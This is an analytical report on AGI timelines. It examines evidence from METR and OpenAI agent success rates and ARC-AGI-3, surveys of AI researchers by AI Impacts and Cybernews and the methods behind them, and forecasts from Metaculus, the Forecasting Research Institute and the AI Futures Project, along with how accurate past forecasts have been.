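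METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In separate, independent trials, AI agents carried out research projects from start to finish, but the experts who had originally done that research rejected the results.

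In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in its own researchers' work in October 2026, agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

Those rates have risen quickly. In March, they were 23% for the shorter tasks and 13% for the longer ones. In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The comparison isn't perfect, since researchers may hand over different tasks as they learn what agents can do.

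In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam is less impressed, because most employers need work to succeed far more than half the time. He calculates that agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete successfully 80% of the time, is only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests and a general index of AI capability would put the horizon 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 41 times higher than Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such estimates would predict.

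Part of this gap arises because METR compares agents with capable newcomers, such as freelance contractors, who have never seen the project before. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the field could finish the same task up to ten times faster. If that estimate is right, other causes must explain a remaining gap of about three or four times. One may be how the work is marked, since METR found that agents do substantially worse when people assess the whole piece of work than when it is checked automatically.

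The comparison with newcomers also hides a weakness in continual learning, the ability to keep learning while doing a job. A contractor who stays for a year learns the code, the customers and her colleagues' habits. A language model's internal settings usually stay fixed after training, so it must rely on notes and whatever text it can take in at once. Astra's lower score with the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness suggests that a model's own notes can be a poor substitute for memory, even within a single game. None of these tests measures whether a model improves at a job over several months.

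Solving hard problems also seems to be different from doing difficult jobs. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra, a November model, as able to solve extremely hard problems but very poor at working out what its user wants. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits the pattern in METR's and OpenAI's data.

### Does AGI already exist?

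The case that AGI already exists is that today's best models are both broad and highly capable. They write software, prove theorems, translate between languages and learn new games. They do some things badly, but no person is good at everything either, and someone who cannot drive or has lost the ability to form new memories is still intelligent. On this view, it is unfair to deny that a machine is AGI because of the things it does badly.

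This argument is strongest if AGI means matching the typical person on most cognitive tasks, as it does in this report and for Genewein and colleagues. A typical person can't write software, let alone complete a week-long software project. Many of the failures above also involve expert work. For example, no model designed a test that METR could use, but most people couldn't have done so either.

ARC Prize defines AGI differently, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, AGI has not arrived if there is even one skill that people learn easily and machines don't. ARC Prize also thinks a true AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, and Astra's best score with that harness was 62.7%. When it launched the benchmark, ARC Prize said that solving it would not prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote after Astra's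 release that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, also denies that Astra is AGI.

Scoring schemes such as the one in *A Definition of AGI* make it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Two people could agree on a model's score for every component, and therefore on what the model can do, but still disagree about whether the total amounts to AGI.

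Today's systems clearly don't meet some of the stricter definitions of AGI. OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, so they don't meet the Forecasting Research Institute's 90th-percentile standard even in the occupation their makers know best. They fall short of high-level machine intelligence for the same reason.

By the typical-person standard, the failures that matter are at things ordinary people do well, such as remembering what they learned last month or understanding what a colleague meant. Researchers could test whether AI agents meet this standard by giving them and ordinary recruits the same range of office jobs for six months, with the same instructions and training. If the agents did as well as the recruits in most of the jobs, it would be hard to deny that they were AGI in this sense. If the recruits started behind but overtook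 the agents in most jobs as the recruits gained experience, that would count strongly against the claim that AGI already exists. Until someone runs such a trial, the claim seems defensible but unproven.

### Are present methods enough?

People who think AGI has not arrived may still believe that today's methods will produce it. Genewein and colleagues distinguish between scaling up the present approach and replacing it with a new one. They are discussing the later step from AGI to superintelligence, but the distinction also applies to AGI itself. They think progress could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but that the present approach might equally reach its limits by then. One possible obstacle is a shortage of good training data, which they think developers may overcome by letting models learn from their own actions in simulations and in the real world.

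Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of replacing the present approach. He argues that text contains only a small part of what people know about the world. A child learns that unsupported objects fall by watching and handling them, long before she can read. He thinks a machine needs a "world model", an internal representation of how things behave, so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan ahead. It should learn this largely from video and other sensory data, in his view, and he doesn't expect systems that predict text one piece at a time to reach human-level intelligence.

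LeCun has also argued that such systems are bound to fail at long tasks because their errors accumulate. If each step has an independent chance e of ruining the work, the chance of getting through n steps is

P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

A system with a 1% chance of error at each step completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, but completes 1,000 steps without one less than once in 20,000 attempts.

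The calculation is correct, but its assumptions fit today's agents badly. Agents can notice and fix mistakes, as a programmer does when a test fails. The error rate can also fall, and halving a small error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a system can manage. METR's tests of GPT-5 also provide some evidence that errors are not independent. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the main problem, tasks of similar length should have had more similar success rates. It seems more likely that the model lacked something that particular tasks required.

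Results from ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with the claim that systems descended from language models can't form and use a model of a new environment. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact descriptions of the objects, the rules and the moves it still had to make. When it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then extended it to handle combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. But a maze with fixed rules is far simpler than a kitchen, so these results don't refute LeCun's argument about physical experience.

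It isn't always clear what counts as a present method. OpenAI describes Astra as the product of pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment research, so it is already more than a predictor of text. If a future system combined a language model with video training and lasting memory, both sides could say they were right. The uncertainty about what counts also makes it hard to interpret the poll in which just over half of researchers thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.

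A fair test would therefore have to define "present methods" in advance, for example as neural networks that learn from large datasets and then from reinforcement learning, with settings that stay fixed in use. The view that these methods are enough would look less likely if horizons on checkable tasks kept doubling for several years while models made little progress on judgement or on learning during a job. It would look less likely still if progress on checkable tasks stalled despite much larger training runs. LeCun's view would be hard to defend if a system built with these methods became as useful as an experienced employee after a few months in a job, or could plan reliably in unfamiliar physical surroundings.

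The results so far suggest that present methods can go further than many critics expected, especially where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's rising success rates suggest that some of this progress carries over to real work. But an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks is far below what an employer expects of staff, and nobody has yet shown that more training of the same kind will produce good judgement.

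## What do surveys of AI researchers say about reaching AGI?

Tests of today's systems don't settle how far off AGI is, so many people turn to the opinions of AI researchers. The longest-running surveys come from AI Impacts, which asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the latest round, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2042. That date depends heavily on how the question is worded, and the survey can't measure the chance that HLMI never arrives.

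### The four rounds

AI Impacts emails people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022, it contacted authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022, it invited only a random half of them, because the rest were needed for another survey. Since 2023, it has tried to reach every author from six venues.

Each date below is the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%. The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the last round come from Portfolio.

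| Round | People invited | Replies | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors from two conferences | 352 | Above 15% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | Half the authors from two conferences | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | Authors from six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | Authors from six venues | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

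AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies from the last round, after excluding people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers were 21 months old by then, so they predate most of the systems described in the previous section.

Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 19 years earlier. Since eight years also passed, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The biggest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the date moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT was released between those two surveys.

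AI Impacts also widened its invitations in 2023, but this probably didn't produce a false shift, because authors from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. The wording hardly changed, since nearly all the questions are repeated from round to round.

Expected dates for particular tasks changed less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the same tasks in 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel, and on average the expected dates moved only one year earlier. For 15 of the 18 tasks that also appeared in 2016, respondents in the later rounds gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had, even though the expected date for HLMI had moved earlier. One explanation is that the HLMI date reflects researchers' general mood about AI more than their assessment of what machines still have to learn. But researchers already expected most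 of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates had much less room to move earlier.

### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways and randomly assigns half the respondents to each. One half estimates how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is feasible. The other half estimates the probability that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

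If people held settled views about HLMI, both versions of the question should give about the same result. In the 2023 survey, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

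One possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90% assumes that it will. A doubter has to reject that assumption by writing "never", but if asked about the next 40 years, she can simply write 30%. People may also avoid extreme probabilities, so that someone almost certain of HLMI within 40 years still writes 80%. Either effect would push the second group's date later, and the survey can't show which group's answers are closer to what researchers really think.

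Wording doesn't explain the shift between 2022 and 2023, though, because even the later of the two 2023 dates implied a shorter wait than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts have to turn thousands of these into a single forecast. They start by fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers. Grace and colleagues use the gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times. It gives the probability that HLMI has arrived within t years as

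F(t) = (1 ÷ Γ(k)) × ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

where k controls the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. When k is 1, the formula simplifies to

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ)

Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 19% within 20 years and 34% within 40 years. The simple version of the curve passes through all three points if θ is about 95 years. It then reaches 50% after 66 years and 90% after 219 years, although she gave no estimate beyond 40 years.

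Averaging all respondents' forecast curves can give a different date for a 50% chance than the typical respondent gives. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which covers the 2016 round, the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 100 years, or 2116, but the combined forecast reached 50% only in 2136. The question wording may explain some of the difference, since the combined forecast also includes people who gave probabilities instead of dates.

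Surveying more people gives a more precise average, but it doesn't make their views more alike. Grace and colleagues point out that their 2023 forecast had a narrower margin of error than their 2022 one because more people answered, and that respondents still disagreed widely.

### Can the survey measure the chance of "never"?

The gamma curve assumes that HLMI arrives eventually. Whatever the values of k and θ, F(t) approaches 100% as t increases. The researcher in the example might believe that the chance levels off at 40% because machines will never master some abilities. Her three answers would be the same, and the fitted curve would still pass 50% in 66 years.

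People who think HLMI will never arrive do affect the result. In 2023, some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, and Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100 million years. Someone who wrote "never" for all three probabilities therefore gets a curve that stays close to zero over any period of practical interest. In 2022, the analysts replaced such answers with the latest year that any other respondent had given.

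A small share of respondents saying "never" barely changes the 50% date. If 4% say it, the average probability among the others has to reach about 52% for the overall average to reach 50%. If 20% say it, the others' average has to reach 62.5%, which would delay the date noticeably.

The fitted curve is reasonable for estimating when the combined forecast reaches 50%, but not for estimating the chance that HLMI never arrives. It treats "never" as "extremely late" and removes partial doubts like those of the researcher in the example. The question's assumption of undisrupted science also excludes some ways HLMI might fail to arrive. The formula can make the curve approach 100% in the distant future regardless of researchers' opinions.

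### Why full automation comes so much later

In every round of the survey, researchers have predicted that full automation of labour would come at least 56 years after HLMI. This gap is odd because their definitions make the two milestones nearly the same. Both questions tell respondents to consider only what is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers to the question about HLMI, and a different 774 to the one about full automation. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences between the questions.

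The most obvious difference is that respondents answered questions about specific jobs before estimating when full automation would happen. They first estimated when four occupations would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for that too. People who answered the HLMI question weren't asked about these jobs first, so they may have given less thought to physical work.

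If that is the reason, the later date may be the more carefully considered one, since neither milestone can arrive until machines can do the hardest work. But picturing one difficult obstacle may also lead people to exaggerate it. AI Impacts could test whether the warm-up explains the gap by giving it to some of the HLMI group. If their dates moved most of the way towards those for full automation, the warm-up would be the main cause.

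The gap might also arise partly because only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume no major disruption. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since respondents would have to expect disruptions that set AI back by decades.

The gap also looks bigger in years than in probabilities. In the 2023 round, the combined forecast for HLMI was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, a rise of about two percentage points a year. For full automation, it was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, a rise of about half a point a year. On a curve that flat, lowering everyone's probability by ten points would delay the 50% date by about 20 years. At the 10% level, the two milestones were only ten years apart.

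Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would take 19 years to reach human level, getting there in 2042. That date is much closer to the HLMI forecast than to the forecast for full automation. However, HLMI requires every area to reach human level, so the slowest areas matter more than the median one. The last part of the distance may also be the hardest.

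AGI as defined here is easier to reach than HLMI, so neither date is a forecast of AGI. Anyone with consistent views should expect AGI no later than HLMI, and probably earlier.

### Surveys that offer "never" as an answer

A survey can measure outright doubt better if it offers "never" as an option, because sceptics then don't have to volunteer it. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes an early survey of this kind, from 2012–13. Its respondents answered long before large language models existed, so a newer poll is a better guide to current opinion.

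Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews held an online poll of 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech, Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it first learned. This definition is easier to meet than that of HLMI, because it covers only intellectual work and sets no condition on cost.

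Of respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and 3.9% thought nobody could build it. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected AGI by about 2031, more than a decade before the HLMI date in the last AI Impacts round. The easier definition probably explains some of this difference, and nearly two years of progress between the surveys may explain some of the rest.

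The 3.9% is four of the 103 respondents. Even if the 103 were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 10%. An online poll by a news site is unlikely to be a random sample, so the uncertainty is larger than that.

The 3.9% also doesn't measure how likely researchers think it is that AGI never arrives, because the poll recorded only each person's best guess. Someone who expects AGI in 15 years might still see a one-in-four chance that it never comes. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a better idea of this doubt. Its median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, which leaves 20% for a later date or never.

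### Do researchers think present methods are enough?

Doubts about today's methods are much more common than doubts about AGI itself. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The sample was small, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the first group may not be a majority of researchers.

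Alliancy takes the result to mean that most respondents don't think current progress will be enough to reach AGI. That is a fair reading, since 54 of the 103 researchers said that AGI would take a breakthrough. But most don't think AGI is far off, as 68 said that it already existed or would arrive within five years. Those numbers add up to 122, so at least 19 people gave both answers, and some researchers evidently expect the breakthrough soon.

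### Who is missing from the surveys

Most of the people AI Impacts invites don't reply, and a larger sample doesn't solve that problem. Suppose that 10% of those invited respond, and half of them expect HLMI before 2042. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5%, if every non-respondent disagreed, to 95%, if they all agreed. Only evidence about the people who didn't reply can narrow that range.

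AI Impacts has tried hard to limit the problem. In 2023, it offered each respondent $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a trial in which people offered money replied more often. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views about its dangers. She adds that another recent survey of AI researchers, which was 53% larger, had a response rate of only 4%.

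Grace and her colleagues also looked up public information about 369 people who replied in 2023 and 589 who didn't. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. But citation counts made no significant difference to people's HLMI dates, and women are only about a tenth of the field, so these imbalances probably don't change the overall date much.

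Researchers in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply. Respondents who earned their first degree there expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest, so a more representative sample might have produced a slightly earlier date.

Even if everyone invited had responded, the survey would have missed some researchers. Portfolio says that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the latest round, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. These researchers have seen unreleased systems and may know more about where the technology is heading. But their careers, and often their shares, depend on its success, which gives them a motive for optimism.

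Many sceptics are also missing from the sample. None of the six venues specialises in robotics, even though HLMI includes physical work. The philosophers and cognitive scientists who doubt that machines can match people mostly publish elsewhere. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. That seems plausible, since someone who thinks AI is a dead end has little reason to work on it.

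In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so committed believers or sceptics are unlikely to dominate the results. This also means that most of the answers are quick estimates from people who know the technology well but have little practice in forecasting.

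## What do forecasters expect, and how accurate have such forecasts been?

People who forecast regularly disagree about AGI as much as researchers do, with central estimates that run from before 2030 to after 2050. Most of this spread seems to come from different beliefs about progress, and less from different definitions of AGI. In recent years, forecasters have underestimated AI's future capabilities more often than overestimated them, but nobody has a tested record of predicting anything like AGI decades ahead.

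### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute polls both AI experts and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about world politics. In spring 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median estimate of the year this happens is 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

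The experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so their overall median must be later than that. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80). If the conditional chance rises steadily from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, it reaches 62.5% in the late 2050s.

Combining medians from two questions can give a badly wrong answer, though. Suppose three experts answer as follows:

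| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| C | 95% | 90% | about 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own overall forecasts is only 25%.

The panellists are also predicting one another's opinions, and a panel might take years to agree that AGI had arrived. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a different question, which asked what share of panellists in 2030 would describe AI progress as "rapid". That share isn't the probability of rapid progress, because a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 30% chance might expect nearly everyone to choose "rapid" if it happens and nearly nobody otherwise. Her best single guess for the share would then be close to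 zero. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability of an event.

Panellists have recently come to expect more from AI. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked them to rate how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

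### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines the predictions of anyone who wants to take part. About 1,700 people have forecast the date of the first "weakly general" AI system. Metaculus originally called this question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* To meet its criteria, a single system must:

- pass a Turing test, by convincing judges in conversation that it is human;
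- score at least 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous words such as "it" refer to;
- reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from pictures of the pages, having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

A typical college-educated person could easily do all of these. Metaculus requires more in *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send images and audio. It must also assemble a model car and do well on tests of knowledge and programming.

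The forecast dates moved later overall between 2025 and June 2026. In July 2025, the median forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was May 2027, about 22 months away. By June 2026, after nearly a year of fast progress, it was June 2028, about 24 months away. The median for the harder question moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 that October, then back to February 2033 by June 2026.

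The exact criteria may explain part of the delay. Models that learn from huge amounts of web text have probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and companies usually train chatbots to admit that they are machines. Someone also has to show, or credibly claim, that one system meets all four criteria. A system could therefore be far more capable than the question was meant to require and still not count.

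In April 2026, Manifold's betting market *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the harder question, gave an expected date of 2036. Manifold reports an average, which very late dates affect more than a median, so its users aren't necessarily more sceptical.

### How AI Futures turns trends into dates

The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead forecast several milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

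Their original method relied on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. They chose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, estimated how much effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would produce it, and projected when a company would have that much. But they found it hard to say which horizon was long enough, and they disagreed about how much the trend would speed up.

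They now put most weight on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the simplest version of the method assumes that the uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a fixed rate. The wait is then

months = T × log₂((U₁ − 1) ÷ (U₀ − 1))

where T is the doubling time, U₀ is today's uplift and U₁ is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo's central estimates are a doubling time of five months, an uplift of 2 today and an uplift of 20 on arrival. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which means spring 2028 if the count starts in August 2026.

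The length of the wait depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo uses 1.04, the low end of a METR study's results, as a rough lower bound, which would lengthen the wait to 44 months. METR thinks its study probably underestimated the benefit, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

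The group's full model uses these estimates to set up a simulation in which AI gradually speeds up AI research while the supply of chips and researchers also changes. In a third method, the group estimates how much the leading AI company would earn by the time it had an Automated Coder, then projects revenue forward from the trend in AI capabilities.

Kokotajlo finds it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all of them. The group says it mostly avoided looking at results while choosing inputs, but may have favoured its existing views without realising it. The model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which Halstead lowers to 60% to allow for mistakes and obstacles that the model leaves out.

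An Automated Coder would not necessarily be AGI. The group also forecasts when an AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for this was less than two and a half years away, according to a reader's comment on the update.

All these forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A delay in reaching the milestones because a government deliberately slowed AI down would therefore not make the forecasts wrong.

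### Definitions or beliefs about progress?

Forecasts seem to depend on how the milestone is defined, since the Metaculus median for the harder milestone is between four and five years later than the median for the easier one.

Respondents' beliefs seem to matter more. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, whom the website AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. AI Impacts used the same definition in a December 2024 survey, and its combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. The two surveys calculated their dates slightly differently, but most of the 12-year gap probably reflects who answered.

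The gap between Kokotajlo's forecast and that of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is even harder to explain by differences in definition. His median is about 20 years earlier than theirs, even though he is predicting an AI that matches top experts, which seems more demanding than the institute's 90th-percentile standard. The institute's limit on cost and his assumption about technical feasibility might explain a few of those years, but the rest must come from different views about how AI will develop.

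One such difference is about whether benchmark scores show how well an AI can do real work. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same scores and still expect AGI decades apart, because one of them thinks high scores are weak evidence of that ability. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away.

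Even people with similar central estimates are often unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes forecasts on all the questions that the institute had asked its experts. About half of the variation in these forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Forecasts that were too slow

A 2022 tournament gives the clearest evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI. The organisers asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, and they report the early results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* AI did better than expected on all four of these tests:

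| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

How bad these forecasts look depends on how closely the four results are connected. If the results were independent, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would give about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four. But the same advances in language models helped with every test, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake about AI progress instead of four separate ones. If all four results were bound to occur whenever the least likely one did, the chance of all four would be 2.3%.

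Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some specialists accept this explanation and expect forecasts to improve. Others think the superforecasters' usual method of starting from how often similar things have happened and adjusting slightly doesn't work for AI. A theory such as "larger models will keep improving predictably" may work better for AI, even though grand theories usually produce poor forecasts.

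Later evidence suggests that experts still underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. It solved five of the 15 problems, and earlier models had between them already solved three, so the advance was smaller than the percentages make it seem.

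The spring 2026 panel also predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

Even forecasters who expect AGI soon have underestimated some developments. The AI Digest group's median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that their typical growth rates would have produced at most about $19 billion even from the correct one. The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to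 high, which it did.

### Forecasts that were too fast

The oldest mistaken forecasts overestimated the speed of AI progress. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Machines clearly could not do that by 1985, though AI now does much of that work.

More recent forecasts have also been too early. According to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI was at one time 18 October 2025. That date passed without any system meeting the criteria.

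The AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* scenario and estimates that AI has progressed 70–90% as fast as the scenario described. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This is impressive for such a detailed prediction, but the project chose the measures and how to combine them, and the grade depends on those choices.

The scenario was least accurate about how people and governments would respond. Public attention to AI rose much less than the authors expected, at least on the survey they had chosen to measure it. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects and making computing power an overriding priority by mid-2026, but neither appears to have happened. The AI Futures Project also admits it overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025.

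The AI Digest group overestimated public concern too. Its median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Its benchmark forecasts were much better. It expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual best was 40.7%. Its forecast was somewhat too high for a programming test and 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test.

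Benchmark scores that rise faster than expected are therefore good evidence against forecasters who expect AGI late because they expect slow technical progress. They are much weaker evidence against Erdil and others who expect high scores but doubt that these will soon lead to AGI.

### Who makes the forecasts, and what they stand to gain

Some of the earliest dates come from people who run AI companies. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, has said superintelligence is "in sight". A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* objects that company heads have an overwhelming motive to give short timelines because they are competing for investors, and compares them to tobacco executives talking about the safety of tobacco.

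Executives' motive to exaggerate is a good reason not to accept their dates on trust, but it doesn't make their claims false. They and their researchers also see unreleased models. Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. But the panel has tended to underestimate AI, so the gap doesn't show who is closer to the truth.

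Independent forecasters have biases too. Someone known for predicting AGI soon, or for dismissing it, may find it embarrassing to change their mind.

The choice of panellists also matters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), only 63 of the 277 experts who responded were computer scientists, while 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at policy think tanks. Economists may understand better than engineers why new technology spreads slowly, but the institute's AGI question is mainly about what a system on the market can do. A panel with more computer scientists might give an earlier date. When the institute's experts and superforecasters disagree, the experts tend to expect more progress.

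The AI Digest group was even less representative. Most members with AI experience had worked in the field for five years or less, and three-quarters of the group thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

### From next year's benchmarks to AGI

Forecasters' short-term records give little basis for choosing among their dates for AGI. In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions settled so far and their views on long-term risks was close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as those who expected it later.

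Skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to predicting when AGI will arrive. Someone predicting next year's benchmark score can look at several years of results and will soon find out whether she was right. A forecaster who predicts AGI for 2050 has no earlier case to study and will get no clear feedback for decades.

Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Combining their forecasts made them much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend rule. These simple rules have a similar limitation when applied to AGI. Assuming no change means predicting that AGI will never arrive, and extending a trend gives a date only if someone knows what level of performance amounts to AGI. AI Futures had this problem with time horizons.

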